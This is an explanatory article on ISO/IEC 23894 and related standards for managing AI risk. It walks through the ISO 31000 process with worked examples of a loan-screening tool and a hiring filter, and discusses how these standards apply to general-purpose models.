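# ISO/IEC 23894 and AI risk management standards for general-purpose and foundation models

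## Risk management standards and the models they now have to cover

ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), is the international standard on managing risk from artificial intelligence. It is meant for any organisation that develops, produces, deploys or uses products with AI in them, from a bank with a credit-scoring tool to the maker of a large language model. It draws heavily on ISO 31000, an older and more general standard, and copies its clause structure. Its drafters mostly had in mind AI systems built for a single purpose. Much recent work on AI risk management is about how far the older process applies to the models that now cause the most concern, which can do many different tasks.

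### Who writes the standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are both based in Geneva, and their members are national standards bodies, such as ANSI in the United States, BSI in the United Kingdom and SAC in China. The two organisations work together on information technology through a joint technical committee, JTC 1. Its subcommittee for artificial intelligence, SC 42, first met in April 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024) and has grown quickly. The *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025) lists 49 participating and 26 observing national bodies, more than 800 experts, 40 published documents and 61 active projects.

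Participating members must vote on the committee's drafts and contribute to its meetings, while observing members receive the documents and may comment. Each country has one vote. AI companies cannot vote, but a national body can appoint their staff to a working group as experts, who act in a personal capacity. These rules are in the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2026), a single rulebook scheduled to replace the separate supplements for ISO, IEC and JTC 1 on 5 October 2026 (ISO, 2026). ISO/IEC 23894 was developed and approved under an earlier edition.

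Under the current rules a standard passes through these stages:

| Stage | Document | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Preliminary work item | The committee explores an idea, which lapses after 24 months without a proposal |
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it, and at least five of them nominate experts (four in small committees) |
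| Preparatory | Working draft | Experts in a working group write the text |
| Committee | Committee draft | National bodies comment, for 8 to 16 weeks per draft, until the chair finds consensus |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | All national bodies vote over 12 weeks |
| Approval | Final draft | All national bodies vote over six weeks, with no further technical changes |
| Publication | International Standard | ISO and IEC publish the text within six weeks |

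"Consensus" here is a technical term for general agreement, marked by "the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important interest, and reached by a process that tries to take every party's view into account. A member that keeps objecting has a right to be heard and can appeal, but it has no veto. The committee's leadership alone judges whether consensus exists.

The formal votes come later. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. If all 49 participating members of SC 42 voted, and nobody else did, 33 votes in favour would satisfy the two-thirds rule, but 13 against would still defeat the draft because 13 is more than a quarter of 49. A fairly small group of countries with technical objections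 can therefore stop an AI standard, so drafters have good reason to settle disputes before the vote.

An ISO standards project is automatically cancelled if it does not reach the approval stage within 36 months, though it can get one extension of up to a year. ISO/IEC 23894 had a project editor by October 2020 and was published in February 2023. Committees that need to publish sooner, or that cannot reach enough agreement, can issue a Technical Specification or a Technical Report instead. A Technical Specification suits a subject still in development. It may contain requirements and can skip the enquiry vote. A Technical Report provides only information and cannot contain requirements or recommendations.

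### "Should" and "shall"

The ISO/IEC drafting rules give "shall" and "should" different meanings. "Shall" marks a requirement, an objectively verifiable criterion that an organisation must meet to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course of action that the committee considers particularly suitable without ruling out others. The rules also forbid unverifiable requirements. For instance, a standard may not require a product to be "sufficiently strong", because that is a matter of opinion.

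ISO/IEC 23894 is a guidance standard, so its recommendations use "should". For example, top management should consider how it communicates its policies on AI risk to stakeholders. An auditor could do little with that wording, because a company whose directors discussed the matter briefly and then dropped it has arguably followed the advice. If the wording were "top management shall publish its AI risk policy and review it every twelve months", the auditor could ask for the policy and check the dates.

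An organisation can be certified only to a standard that sets requirements, because a certificate is an outside body's statement that the organisation meets them (ISO itself issues no certificates). ANSI's *It's crystal clear. No certification to ISO 26000 guidance standard* (2010) applied this reasoning to ISO 26000, a guidance standard on social responsibility whose text describes any claim of certification as a misrepresentation. IAF's *Certification to ISO 31000:2009, Risk management* (2017), a resolution of what was then the worldwide association of accreditation bodies, ruled out accredited certification to the edition of ISO 31000 then in force. A company that advertises itself as "certified to ISO 31000" is therefore claiming something the accreditation system does not offer.

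Neither kind of standard is binding by itself, but a law or contract can make one binding by referring to it. A customer could, for example, write ISO/IEC 23894 into a purchase agreement. The two parties would then have to work out what counts as a breach, because the standard is worded as recommendations, using "should".

### The process in ISO 31000

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), known as ISO 31000, applies to risk of any kind in any organisation. ISO confirmed the 2018 edition in 2023. A revision is now under way, and ISS's *Risk management* (2026), an entry in the Serbian standards institute's catalogue, lists a committee draft with a stage date of 1 March 2026. The standard's core process is simple enough to follow through one example, a bank that wants software to screen loan applications.

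1. **Scope, context and criteria.** The bank decides what the exercise covers and sets its risk criteria, the terms on which it will judge whether a risk is acceptable. It might decide that the rate of wrongful refusals may not differ between men and women by more than a set margin.
2. **Risk identification.** It looks for risk sources, meaning things that can give rise to risk, such as old lending records that reflect past discrimination, and for the events that could follow from them.
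3. **Risk analysis.** It estimates how likely those events are and how serious the consequences would be.
4. **Risk evaluation.** It compares the estimates with the criteria from the first step and decides whether it has to act.
5. **Risk treatment.** It changes the risk, perhaps by correcting the data or by having a person review every refusal. Whatever remains afterwards is the residual risk.

Throughout, the bank consults the people affected, monitors whether its estimates still hold, and records what it did. Identification, analysis and evaluation together make up risk assessment. The word "evaluation" can confuse readers who come from AI, because developers use it for a test of what a model can do. Such a test supplies evidence for the analysis in step 3. Risk evaluation, in step 4, means comparing the analysed risk with the criteria, and it needs no test if the evidence is already there.

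If the bank sets its criteria only after seeing the results, it can choose criteria that the software already meets.

### Two meanings of "risk"

ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The effect can be good or bad, so risk includes an unexpectedly popular product as well as a lawsuit. Safety standards use the word differently. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for committees that deal with safety, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. According to a note in ISO/IEC 23894, this difference often causes confusion. ISO/IEC 23894 builds on ISO 31000, so it uses the organisational definition.

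The two definitions can lead to opposite decisions. In a hypothetical example, a developer is about to release a model with a flaw that lets users obtain working help with attacks on hospital computers. Repairing the flaw would delay the release and cost $20 million in sales. Releasing the model as it is would create a 1% chance of an attack that injures 500 patients, which the developer expects would cost it $100 million in claims and lost customers. Measured against commercial objectives, the flaw carries an expected loss of $1 million and the repair a loss of $20 million, so the developer should release the model. Under the safety definition, the developer should release it only if a 1% chance of 500 injured patients is tolerable. Few safety engineers would accept that chance, and they would not count the lost sales as part of the risk.

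ISO 31000 lets each organisation choose its own objectives, so a developer that includes the safety of strangers among them will count harm to strangers as a risk, as a safety engineer would. ISO/IEC 23894 also mentions risks to individuals and societies alongside risks to the organisation. But whether such harm is counted still depends on the objectives the organisation chooses, and it is most tempted to leave out harm to people who are neither its customers nor able to sue it.

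ISO 31000 allows an organization to treat a risk by buying insurance, which moves the loss to someone else but doesn't reduce the number of patients who get hurt. For this reason, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes its sequence of steps from ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 but gives priority to Guide 51 on content. It leaves out risk transfer and risk acceptance because neither reduces harm.

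### Models without a single purpose

The bank's loan software is narrow AI: someone built it for one task, and the task tells the bank where to look for trouble. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into many different products. The large language models behind today's chatbots and coding agents are the familiar examples. "Foundation model" is a common name for much the same thing, with the stress on what others build on top. "Frontier AI" is narrower as used here, and covers only the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can leave the frontier without changing at all, simply because a better one comes out. (Usage varies, and Ziosi and colleagues treat "frontier" and "general-purpose" as near synonyms.)

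The first step of the process, setting the scope, is difficult for a general-purpose model because the organisation has to say what its system is for. Guide 51 stresses intended use, and ISO/IEC 23894 describes systems that combine technologies "for specific use cases". The developer of a general-purpose model can truthfully list writing, programming, research, conversation and any other use customers find, but such a broad answer gives very little guidance for the later steps. The developer also has to consider how people might misuse the model. Ziosi and colleagues judge the methods for anticipating misuse immature, and report that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

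The developer also has little direct contact with most of the people its model affects. For example, a small firm may build a tutoring app on the model and sell the app to a school. The developer knows how it trained the model, the firm knows what instructions and safeguards it added, and the school knows the pupils. Risk analysis needs all three kinds of knowledge. ISO/IEC 23894 recognises part of this difficulty. It notes that intellectual property, contracts and market conditions can limit how far a supplier can track what customers do with its system, and it recommends recording those limits in the risk process.

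The bank specified its loan software before anyone built it, but nobody writes a comparable specification for a large language model. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of data, then tests it to find out which abilities it has acquired, including unwelcome ones. The results are provisional because a model's abilities also depend on how users prompt it, which tools it can use and what software surrounds it. A careful risk assessment completed in March can be out of date in June, when a customer connects the same model to a web browser and a payment account.

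ISO/IEC 23894 still applies to general-purpose models, since its scope covers all AI and its principles include watching for previously unknown risks. Ziosi and colleagues hold that the existing AI risk standards mainly address narrow systems, yet they arrange all the open problems they list under the standard sequence of risk management steps. That sequence seems to apply to general-purpose models too, but what to do within each step is much less settled.

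Several documents now apply to AI risk management. ISO 31000 sets out a general process for managing any kind of risk, and ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, adapts that process to AI. Both contain only guidance. ISO/IEC 42001, also published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system (the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to govern its work with AI), so auditors can certify organisations against it. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is separate and voluntary, with profiles that adapt it to particular sectors and technologies. Frontier safety frameworks are AI developers' published policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models, and each company can revise its own without a standards body's approval.

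## What ISO/IEC 23894 asks of an organisation

Using ISO/IEC 23894 is voluntary. The standard has 26 pages, the last nine of which are annexes and a bibliography, and it costs 155 Swiss francs, according to its entry in the IEC's online shop (ISO/IEC, *Information technology*, 2023).

ISO/IEC 23894 contains no requirements against which an organisation could be certified. A stock sentence in Clause 2 could mislead readers because it introduces three other standards whose content "constitutes requirements of this document". One of these, ISO 31000, contains only recommendations, and the other two supply vocabulary. Following every recommendation does not exempt an organisation from the law, and the British edition of ISO/IEC 23894 warns that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

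### A supplement to ISO 31000

ISO/IEC 23894 is meant to be read alongside the 2018 edition of ISO 31000, whose clause numbers it shares. Clause 4 covers principles. Clause 5 covers the framework, meaning the leadership, roles and resources that make risk management part of an organisation's ordinary work. Clause 6 covers the process that the bank followed with its loan software.

ISO/IEC 23894 adds guidance where its drafters thought AI needed it, and elsewhere states only that the guidance in the matching clause of ISO 31000 applies. In Clause 5, that one sentence is the whole content of eight of the twelve sub-clauses, including those on putting the framework into practice, checking whether it works and improving it. A NIST table that matches the standard to NIST's own framework similarly describes it as adding AI context "when needed". A company that buys only the AI standard will therefore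 find almost no guidance under several headings.

ISO/IEC 23894 also cites ISO 31000 by date, so under its rule for dated references, only the 2018 edition applies. ISO has closed the comment period on a draft of the next edition, but even after ISO publishes it, ISO/IEC 23894 will still refer to the 2018 edition until SC 42 revises the references.

The publishers' free preview ends partway through Clause 5, but several countries have adopted the standard unchanged, and some of their editions offer more of the text for free. CEN/CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024), the European edition, has a public sample that includes all of Clause 5. BIS's *Information Technology* (2023), a catalogue entry from the Bureau of Indian Standards, lists the Indian edition as identical and without amendments. AZSTAND's *Information technology* (2024), from Azerbaijan's standards institute, is online in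 full, in Azerbaijani. According to its preface, it is identical to the 2023 original, although the date and number of the approval decision are blank in the posted copy. The Azerbaijani text is the source here for everything beyond the European sample.

### The eight principles in Clause 4

Clause 4 is mostly a table that lists the eight principles of ISO 31000 and explains what five of them imply for AI. For the other three, it states that there is no specific guidance beyond ISO 31000. Those three are that risk management should be *integrated* into everything the organisation does, *structured and comprehensive* so that its results are consistent and comparable, and *customized* to the organisation's circumstances and objectives. The last would have benefited from more guidance, because a company whose model ends up in thousands of other firms' products does not have one obvious set of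 circumstances to fit its process to.

**Inclusive.** This principle, on involving stakeholders, has the longest addition. Because AI can affect many people, organisations should seek dialogue with varied groups inside and outside, tell them about harms as well as benefits, and use their feedback in the risk process. According to the table, stakeholders can point out problems with data, especially data about people who are outliers. In the bank's case, recent immigrants with no credit history might notice sooner than the bank's data scientists that the old lending records contain hardly anyone like them. Stakeholders can also explain what they need to know about a system, which will differ between a regulator and a business owner. And they can help decide where a person should oversee automated decisions, what the fairness criteria should be and what counts as bias.

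Letting affected people help define fairness gives them some influence over the risk criteria, which is more than many consultations offer. But the standard does not explain whom to invite or what to do when the groups disagree. This is a serious gap for a general-purpose model, which could affect almost anyone. Clause 6 states that the set of affected people can turn out larger than the organisation first expected and extend to other parts of society, but it gives no method for choosing among them.

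**Dynamic.** Risks change, so organisations should set up structures to notice new technologies, uses and actors. The standard gives three reasons why this matters especially for AI: the systems change through continuous learning, customers' expectations shift quickly, and the law does too. Continuous learning describes a fraud detector that retrains on each week's transactions better than it describes a typical large language model, which the developer usually freezes before release and later replaces with a new version. The risks of such a model change mostly because people find new uses for it or connect it to new tools, and the recommendation covers those changes too.

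**Best available information.** ISO/IEC 23894 advises developers to track how their systems are used, and adds that users can keep records throughout a system's life. It also acknowledges that there may be little historical data. A developer whose model has just acquired a new ability has no past record of it to work from, unlike an insurer pricing house fires, which has decades of claims. The table entry also includes the organisation's internal use of AI, which matters because a developer's own staff may work with a new model well before any customer does.

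**Human and cultural factors.** Organisations should look at how an AI system interacts with "pre-existing societal patterns" in ways that affect people. One example is the bank's old lending records, which carry traces of past discrimination. The listed effects include those on equitable outcomes, privacy, freedom of expression, employment, the environment and human rights broadly, but not damage to the organisation's own business.

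**Continual improvement.** Organisations should consider previously unidentified risks, follow the successes and failures of AI elsewhere, and keep up with research. A developer that follows this advice would study a rival's accident as well as its own. But it would depend on the rival to publish the details, and this entry contains no recommendation that organisations share theirs.

### Leadership, roles and context in Clause 5

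Clause 5 starts by separating the governing body's role from management's. The governing body, such as a board of directors, sets the organisation's objectives and its risk appetite, meaning the amount and kind of risk it is willing to take. Management identifies, assesses and treats the risks. At the bank, the directors would decide roughly how much unfairness and financial loss they could accept from automated lending, and managers would turn that decision into limits for the loan software. For the board's role, the clause refers to ISO/IEC 38507, a separate standard on the governance of AI, which covers, among other things, how using AI might change an organisation's risk appetite.

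Under Clause 5, top management should consider issuing public statements about its commitment to managing AI risk, in order to increase stakeholders' confidence. The clause does not suggest publishing the risk assessment or the risk criteria, so a company could follow this advice with a few paragraphs on its website, and readers would have little to check. Managers should also identify and allocate the specialised resources that AI risk needs, but the text does not indicate how much would be enough.

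The standard recommends naming who has authority to address AI risks and who is responsible for setting up and monitoring the process for addressing them. These roles can differ, since an employee who monitors the process may discover that a model is unsafe, but only somebody with authority can hold back its release. The standard does not specify how senior these people should be, whether one person may hold both roles, or whether they should be independent of the team that wants to release the product. Clause 5 relies entirely on ISO 31000 for internal communication and consultation.

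The longest part of the clause is about context, the conditions outside and inside the organisation that affect its risks. CEN/CENELEC print two tables of AI-specific points, one for the external context and one for the internal. The main additions are these:

| Part of the context | What the AI standard adds to ISO 31000 |
|---|---|
| External: law and guidelines | AI laws, ethical guidelines, and guidance for particular sectors |
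| External: trends | Advances in AI, and the social and political implications of deploying it |
| External: stakeholders | How people react to opaque or biased systems, and how they expect to get access to the models |
| External: contracts | Whether a system that keeps learning can still meet guarantees, and who owns data supplied by third parties |
| External: existing systems | A possible comparison between the AI system and whatever it replaces |
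| Internal: culture | New or shifted responsibilities, roles and tasks |
| Internal: capabilities | Loss of human expertise, and tools that let people build systems they do not fully understand |
| Internal: data | Extra demands on quality and completeness |
| Internal: stakeholders | The need to teach people what a system can do and how it can fail |
| Internal: mission, governance and objectives | Nothing |

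Most of these points are a line or two long and work as a checklist, and an organisation could tick nearly all of them without learning much. Some become more useful with a little thought, such as the comparison with an existing system. If the bank's software wrongly refuses 4% of good applicants, it is an improvement if loan officers wrongly refused 7%, but not if they refused 2%. The standard suggests looking at "risk transfers" as well as benefits. For example, the software might make fewer mistakes overall but still leave immigrants worse off, because its mistakes fall mainly on them while the officers' mistakes were spread across all applicants. Frontier AI developers make a related comparison when they estimate a model's marginal risk, the risk it adds compared with a stated baseline.

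Loss of expertise can weaken a safeguard. Suppose the bank has a person review every refusal. If its loan officers have spent five years approving the software's recommendations, they may no longer judge applications well enough to notice a bad recommendation. The bank's risk assessment would probably still count the review as reducing the risk. The internal table mentions deskilling as a change in the resources an organisation needs, but does not connect it to human oversight. An organisation that takes the entry seriously should make that connection.

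The contract entry matters to companies that sell AI. A supplier might guarantee 95% accuracy and then let its system keep learning from customers' data. If accuracy falls to 92%, the supplier has broken its guarantee even though nobody decided to change the product. The standard recommends carefully examining the scope of such contracts. The tables also cover obtaining training data from other companies, but they have no separate entry for a company that builds its product on another company's general-purpose model. The closest is a remark that AI can make networks and dependencies more complex.

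### Does the standard protect the organisation first?

Although the note in ISO/IEC 23894 on the two meanings of "risk" does not settle which one applies, Clause 3 takes its definitions from ISO 31000. Harm to outsiders therefore counts as a risk through its effect on the organisation's objectives. An obvious criticism is that the standard protects the organisation first, and everyone else only when their interests coincide with the organisation's.

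Several passages in the first half of the document support the criticism. The introduction gives the purpose of risk management as "the creation and protection of value", without saying for whom. The advice on public statements is about increasing confidence. The organisation measures its risks against its objectives, yet the internal table has no AI-specific guidance on choosing them. The table does mention fundamental rights, but as a subject of stakeholder expectations, in a row on contractual relationships and commitments.

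The later clauses are much better on this point. According to AZSTAND, an organisation establishing its context should consider whether its AI could injure people, cut them off from essential services, violate human rights or damage the environment. The list of stakeholders to consider includes local communities and groups in society, as well as customers and regulators. The text also recommends ISO 26000, the guidance standard on social responsibility, which covers human rights and labour practices, as a framework for understanding and treating risk.

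In the risk assessment, an organisation should likewise identify what is valuable to individuals, such as their health and privacy, and to societies, such as the environment and fair access to education. It should identify the consequences for all of them, and take particular care to find out whether a technology harms different people from those it benefits. It should analyse the impacts on its business, on individuals and on society separately. For individuals, the analysis should cover safety, bias and the exercise of fundamental rights. For society, it should cover how widely the system reaches different populations and whether it reinforces harm that some groups already suffer.

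In the earlier example, the developer's flawed model could help someone attack hospital computers. A purely commercial assessment could record that attack only as an expected loss of $1 million. Under ISO/IEC 23894, the developer should also separately record a 1% chance of 500 injured people. The directors who have to approve the release, and anyone else who reads the assessment, would then see the risk of injuries.

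But the developer still has to decide how much the injuries matter. AZSTAND's text recommends ranking AI risks by the organisation's own objectives and risk criteria, and it adds nothing to ISO 31000 on comparing the analysed risks with those criteria. The three kinds of impact stay separate during the analysis, and there is no rule for weighing them against each other afterwards and no set limit on injury to outsiders. If the developer's criteria are all financial, it can record the 500 patients, rank the flaw below a $20 million delay and release the model.

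The best defence of the standard is probably its list of objectives. Annex A includes safety, fairness and privacy among the things an organisation should consider, and the guidance on risk criteria recommends that the level of a risk reflect the effect on such objectives. A developer that adopts safety as an objective in its own right would have to count the patients' injuries directly, whatever they cost the company. One that left it out would go against the spirit of the text, and perhaps the letter. However, the annex is informative, meaning it is there to help readers, and the organisation itself judges which objectives matter for its system and context.

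The criticism is too strong if it means that the standard ignores outsiders. An organisation that followed its recommendations would record harm to them, and a company that wanted to treat them well would find useful instructions. But the criticism holds for the decision that follows, because the organisation chooses the objectives, sets the criteria and applies them.

According to a note in the text, consequences for individuals and society can typically lead to consequences for the organisation. For example, a safety incident that injures a user can lead to liability claims, a damaged reputation and lower sales. This is plausible for a car or a medical device, where the injured person knows who made the product, but less so for a general-purpose model. A patient whose operation is cancelled because of a cyberattack will rarely find out which model the attackers used, or whether they used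 one at all. The developer might never hear of the incident, let alone face liability claims or lose sales.

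## The risk process in ISO/IEC 23894, step by step

Clause 6 of ISO/IEC 23894 describes how an organisation should find, judge and reduce the risks of its AI. It opens by recommending separate, narrowly scoped processes for strategy, operations, programmes and individual projects. Projects deserve particular attention because some AI is complex, opaque and hard to predict. Serious problems and lessons from a project should reach the people who manage risk at higher levels.

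A fictional example with made-up numbers shows how the steps fit together. A company receives thousands of job applications a year and plans to use a hiring filter, software that rejects some applicants before a recruiter reads their applications.

| Step | What goes in | What the organisation does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and context | Objectives, the law, an inventory of AI systems | Decides what the exercise covers and whom the system could affect | Boundaries and a list of stakeholders |
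| Risk criteria | Objectives, risk appetite, available measurements | Decides how to measure risk and how much to accept | A method of measurement and a limit |
| Risk identification | The scope, catalogues of risk sources, incident reports, expert opinion | Lists assets, risk sources, events, controls and consequences | A list of risks |
| Risk analysis | The list of risks, test results | Estimates consequences and likelihood | A level for each risk |
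| Risk evaluation | The levels and the criteria | Compares them | A decision on which risks need treatment |
| Risk treatment | The risks that need it | Chooses measures and carries them out | A treatment plan and a residual risk |
| Monitoring and review | Data from use, news of similar systems | Checks whether earlier conclusions still hold | Changes to any earlier step |
| Recording and reporting | The results of every step | Documents them | A record that lets a reader trace each risk |

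### Scope and context

The company should start by listing everywhere it develops or uses AI. Its risk managers may not know that the hiring filter exists if the personnel department bought it as part of a larger recruitment package.

The organisation next sets the scope of the project, which should reflect the purpose of the AI system and the responsibilities of people at different levels of the organisation. *Risk Management and ISO/IEC 23894* (Deussen, 2022), a set of slides by one of the standard's editors, lists further points from ISO 31000, such as the period and location, the tools, and anything the organisation leaves out. The company decides to cover one year of applications for its entry-level jobs and to leave out the interviews that follow, so the risk assessment will not show whether its interviewers are also biased.

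The context includes the stakeholders, and AZSTAND's full text lists nine kinds. The hiring filter's users are the recruiters. The people it rejects also belong on the list, as individuals the system affects. They are neither users nor customers, so a company that considered only the parties it does business with would miss them.

### Risk criteria

ISO 31000 lists seven factors to consider when setting risk criteria, and a table in Clause 6 of ISO/IEC 23894 adds advice on AI for five of them. The company has to decide how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, how to combine them into a level of risk, and what level to accept.

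Here the consequence is that a qualified person loses a chance at a job. The company decides to count how many more qualified applicants from one group, group A, the filter rejects in a year than it would if it rejected them at the same rate as other qualified applicants. These extra rejections happen often, so the company uses their expected number per year as its level of risk and doesn't need a separate probability, as it would for a rarer event such as a discrimination lawsuit. Before testing the filter, the company sets its limit at 50 extra wrongful rejections a year.

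The standard does not specify the number 50 or the method of counting. It recommends setting the level of risk consistently but gives no formula, so a company could choose 5 or 500 and still follow the recommendation. The additions in the table are mostly about knowing the limits of one's measurements. Organisations should take reasonable steps to understand the uncertainty in every part of a system, including its data, software and mathematical models, and the work of the people who collect and label the data. They should keep checking that their measurement methods still suit a fast-moving technology. When deciding how much risk to take, they should also consider their knowledge of AI and their ability to deal with risks that materialise.

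How a company measures a risk can matter as much as the limit it sets. Suppose the filter wrongly rejects 12% of qualified applicants in group A and 8% of other qualified applicants. It then accepts 88% and 92% respectively, so group A's acceptance rate is about 96% of the others'. If the company requires that figure to be at least 90%, it could use the filter unchanged. The same filter fails badly if the company instead counts extra rejections, as the analysis below shows.

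ISO 31000 also recommends deciding how to treat combinations and sequences of risks. ISO/IEC 23894 adds nothing to this, although organisations often use several AI tools in a row. Suppose the company adds a second tool that scores video interviews, with the same error rates as the first and independent errors. About 77% of qualified applicants in group A would pass both, against about 85% of the others. With 5,000 qualified applicants in group A, the combined gap is 360 people a year, but assessing either tool alone would show a gap of no more than 200. If the company set a limit of 250 per tool, both tools would be within it despite the larger combined gap.

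### The objectives in Annex A

Annex A lists eleven AI objectives that the level of risk should reflect: fairness, privacy, safety, security, robustness, accountability, transparency and explainability, ease of maintenance, environmental impact, expertise in AI, and access to good data for training and testing. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, an article introducing the standard, gives the same list as AZSTAND's full text.

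People want safety, fairness and privacy for their own sake, while an organisation wants AI expertise and good data mainly because they help it meet the other objectives. The entry on expertise is still one of the more practical ones. It covers users as well as developers, and recommends that users understand the system well enough to notice wrong decisions and have the authority to overrule them. For the hiring filter, this means a recruiter can reinstate an applicant without asking the software vendor.

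Several entries are narrower than their titles suggest. The safety entry defines safety as not endangering life, health, property or the environment, and its examples are vehicles, factory equipment and robots. The security entry lists data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail) and model theft. These are all attacks on the AI system, and the entry does not mention attacks that people carry out with the system's help, which are a major worry with general-purpose models.

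The objectives can also conflict. To test whether its filter is fair, the company needs to know which applicants belong to group A, and collecting that information puts their privacy at risk. Annex A does not rank the objectives, so the company has to decide how much personal data it can justify collecting for the fairness test.

### Risk identification

Clause 6 divides risk identification into five lists. The first is of assets, which are things of value that could be harmed. The company's own assets include its data, models and reputation. The standard's examples of what individuals value don't include a job, but they are only examples, so the company adds applicants' chances of employment.

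The clause's second list suggests ten places to look for risk sources, including staff, procedures, data, system configuration and dependence on outside parties. Annex B describes seven types of source in more detail. According to AZSTAND's text, this catalogue is not exhaustive, but experience shows it is a useful baseline for an organisation doing its first risk assessment.

| Risk source in Annex B | Why it can cause trouble | In the invented hiring filter |
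|---|---|---|
| Complexity of environment | Designers cannot foresee every situation | Some applicants have career histories unlike any in the training data |
| Lack of transparency and explainability | People cannot tell why a system reached a decision | A recruiter cannot explain a rejection |
| Level of automation | Automated decisions can be unfair or unsafe, and handing control to a person can go wrong | The filter rejects people without human review |
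| Machine learning | Training data can be poor, unrepresentative or tampered with, and a system that keeps learning can change in use | Few past employees came from group A |
| System hardware issues | Components fail, networks slow down, and a model may not suit new hardware | An outage delays some applications |
| System life cycle issues | Design, testing, deployment, maintenance, reuse or retirement can go wrong | The company uses a filter built for sales jobs to screen engineers |
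| Technology readiness | New technology has unknown risks, and mature technology encourages complacency | The vendor has no record with similar employers |

The entry on the life cycle gives an example of reuse. A developer designs a system to recognise faces in photographs shared on social networks, and someone later uses it to look for crime suspects in surveillance footage. The second use needs much higher accuracy because a mistake could lead the police to an innocent person. According to the entry on transparency, too much transparency can also create risks, for example to privacy or security. The company might help rejected applicants by publishing exactly how its filter scores them, but other applicants could then tailor their applications to the filter.

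The organisation next identifies events, using sources such as scientific papers, incident reports on similar systems, field trials, usability studies, simulations and interviews with experts. The event that matters most here is the filter rejecting a qualified applicant from group A.

The fourth list covers controls, the measures already in place. An organisation should consider how well they work and how they fail. The company lets rejected applicants appeal, but of the 300 qualified people in group A whom it rejected last year, only 3 did, so it cannot count on appeals to correct many mistakes.

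The last list covers consequences. Those for the organisation include repair time, lost opportunities, fines, customer litigation and damage to its reputation. The standard also lists threats to people's health or safety as consequences for the organisation, which fits its focus on organisational risk, a focus Deussen's slides also stress. For effects on individuals and society, the standard lets an organisation consider how critical they are in general, since it may be unable to assess each one exactly. This is realistic, but it also lets an organisation be vaguest about harm to other people.

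The company uses these lists to write down its main risk. Because few past employees came from group A, the filter may wrongly reject qualified people from that group more often than qualified people from other groups. Those rejected would miss out on jobs, and the company could face legal claims.

### Risk analysis

The company tests the filter and finds that it wrongly rejects 12% of qualified applicants in group A and 8% of other qualified applicants. About 5,000 qualified people from group A apply each year.

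- At 12%, the filter wrongly rejects 600 of them.
- At 8%, it would wrongly reject 400.
- The difference is 200 extra wrongful rejections a year.

The two percentages are hard to obtain because the company never sees how rejected applicants would have done the job, so somebody has to judge who was qualified. The company could ask experienced recruiters to assess a random sample of applications without seeing the filter's decisions. But if the recruiters share the bias in the old hiring records, they will overlook some of the same people as the filter, and the measured gap will be too small.

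The precision of this estimate also depends on the sample size. If the company checks 500 qualified applicants from group A and 500 from outside it, the 95% margin of error on the four-point gap is about 3.7 points, so the true number of extra rejections could be anywhere from about 15 to about 385 a year. ISO/IEC 23894 gives no target sample size or margin of error.

The separate analysis of effects on individuals should also consider the kinds of personal data involved, the protections against unwanted bias, and the legal and cultural setting, which can change how serious an effect is. Effects on society depend partly on how widely people use the system. If 50 employers of the same size bought the same filter and its errors caused 200 extra wrongful rejections a year at each, the total would be 10,000 a year, but no employer would see more than its own 200.

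Likelihood can be a number or a word such as "rare". It can depend on the number and importance of the risk sources, the frequency of threats, staff motivation, outside conditions and the success of existing controls. According to the text in AZSTAND, organisations should calculate likelihoods only where the results apply and help them decide how to treat the risk, because decisions based on likelihood run into serious problems when nobody can calculate it or the margin of error is large.

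The advice not to invent a probability is sensible, because a made-up figure can look more reliable than it is, but the text does not explain what to do instead. This gap matters most for organisations facing severe events that have never happened, since their level of risk depends heavily on a probability they cannot estimate from past cases. It hardly affects the company, whose filter makes enough mistakes to count.

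### Risk evaluation and treatment

For risk evaluation, ISO/IEC 23894 only refers to ISO 31000. The company compares its best estimate, 200, with its limit of 50 and concludes that it has to act. However, the lower end of its range, 15, is within the limit. A careful company would have decided beforehand whether to judge the filter by the best estimate or the upper end.

For treatment, the standard repeats the seven options in ISO 31000. Applied to the filter, they look like this:

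- **Avoid the risk:** do not use the filter.
- **Take or increase the risk to pursue an opportunity:** use it for more jobs because it saves money.
- **Remove the risk source:** retrain it on data that represents group A properly.
- **Change the likelihood:** have recruiters review its rejections before they become final.
- **Change the consequences:** let rejected applicants apply again within a month.
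- **Share the risk:** buy insurance, or have the vendor pay any claims.
- **Retain the risk by informed decision:** accept the 200.

Insurance would leave the number of extra wrongful rejections at 200. The company chooses human review, and in a trial its recruiters catch 80% of the wrongful rejections in both groups. At that rate, 120 of group A's 600 wrongful rejections would remain, compared with 80 of 400 if group A were wrongly rejected at the same rate as everyone else. The residual risk is 40 extra wrongful rejections a year, which is within the limit of 50.

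This result depends on the recruiters doing equally well for both groups. If they caught 80% of the mistakes among the other applicants but only 70% in group A, 180 people in group A would still lose out, compared with 80 if group A lost out at the same rate as the others. The residual risk would be the difference of 100, which is twice the limit. The overall catch rate could still look respectable, so the company has to measure the two groups separately. The standard recommends verifying that each treatment works and recording the result, but it doesn't go into this level of detail.

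The criterion counts only the difference between the groups, so the company could meet it by making the filter worse for everyone else. If the other applicants' error rate rose to 12%, there would be no extra rejections in group A, but many more wrongful rejections overall. A second limit on total wrongful rejections would prevent that, but Clause 6 contains nothing that would show the company it needs one.

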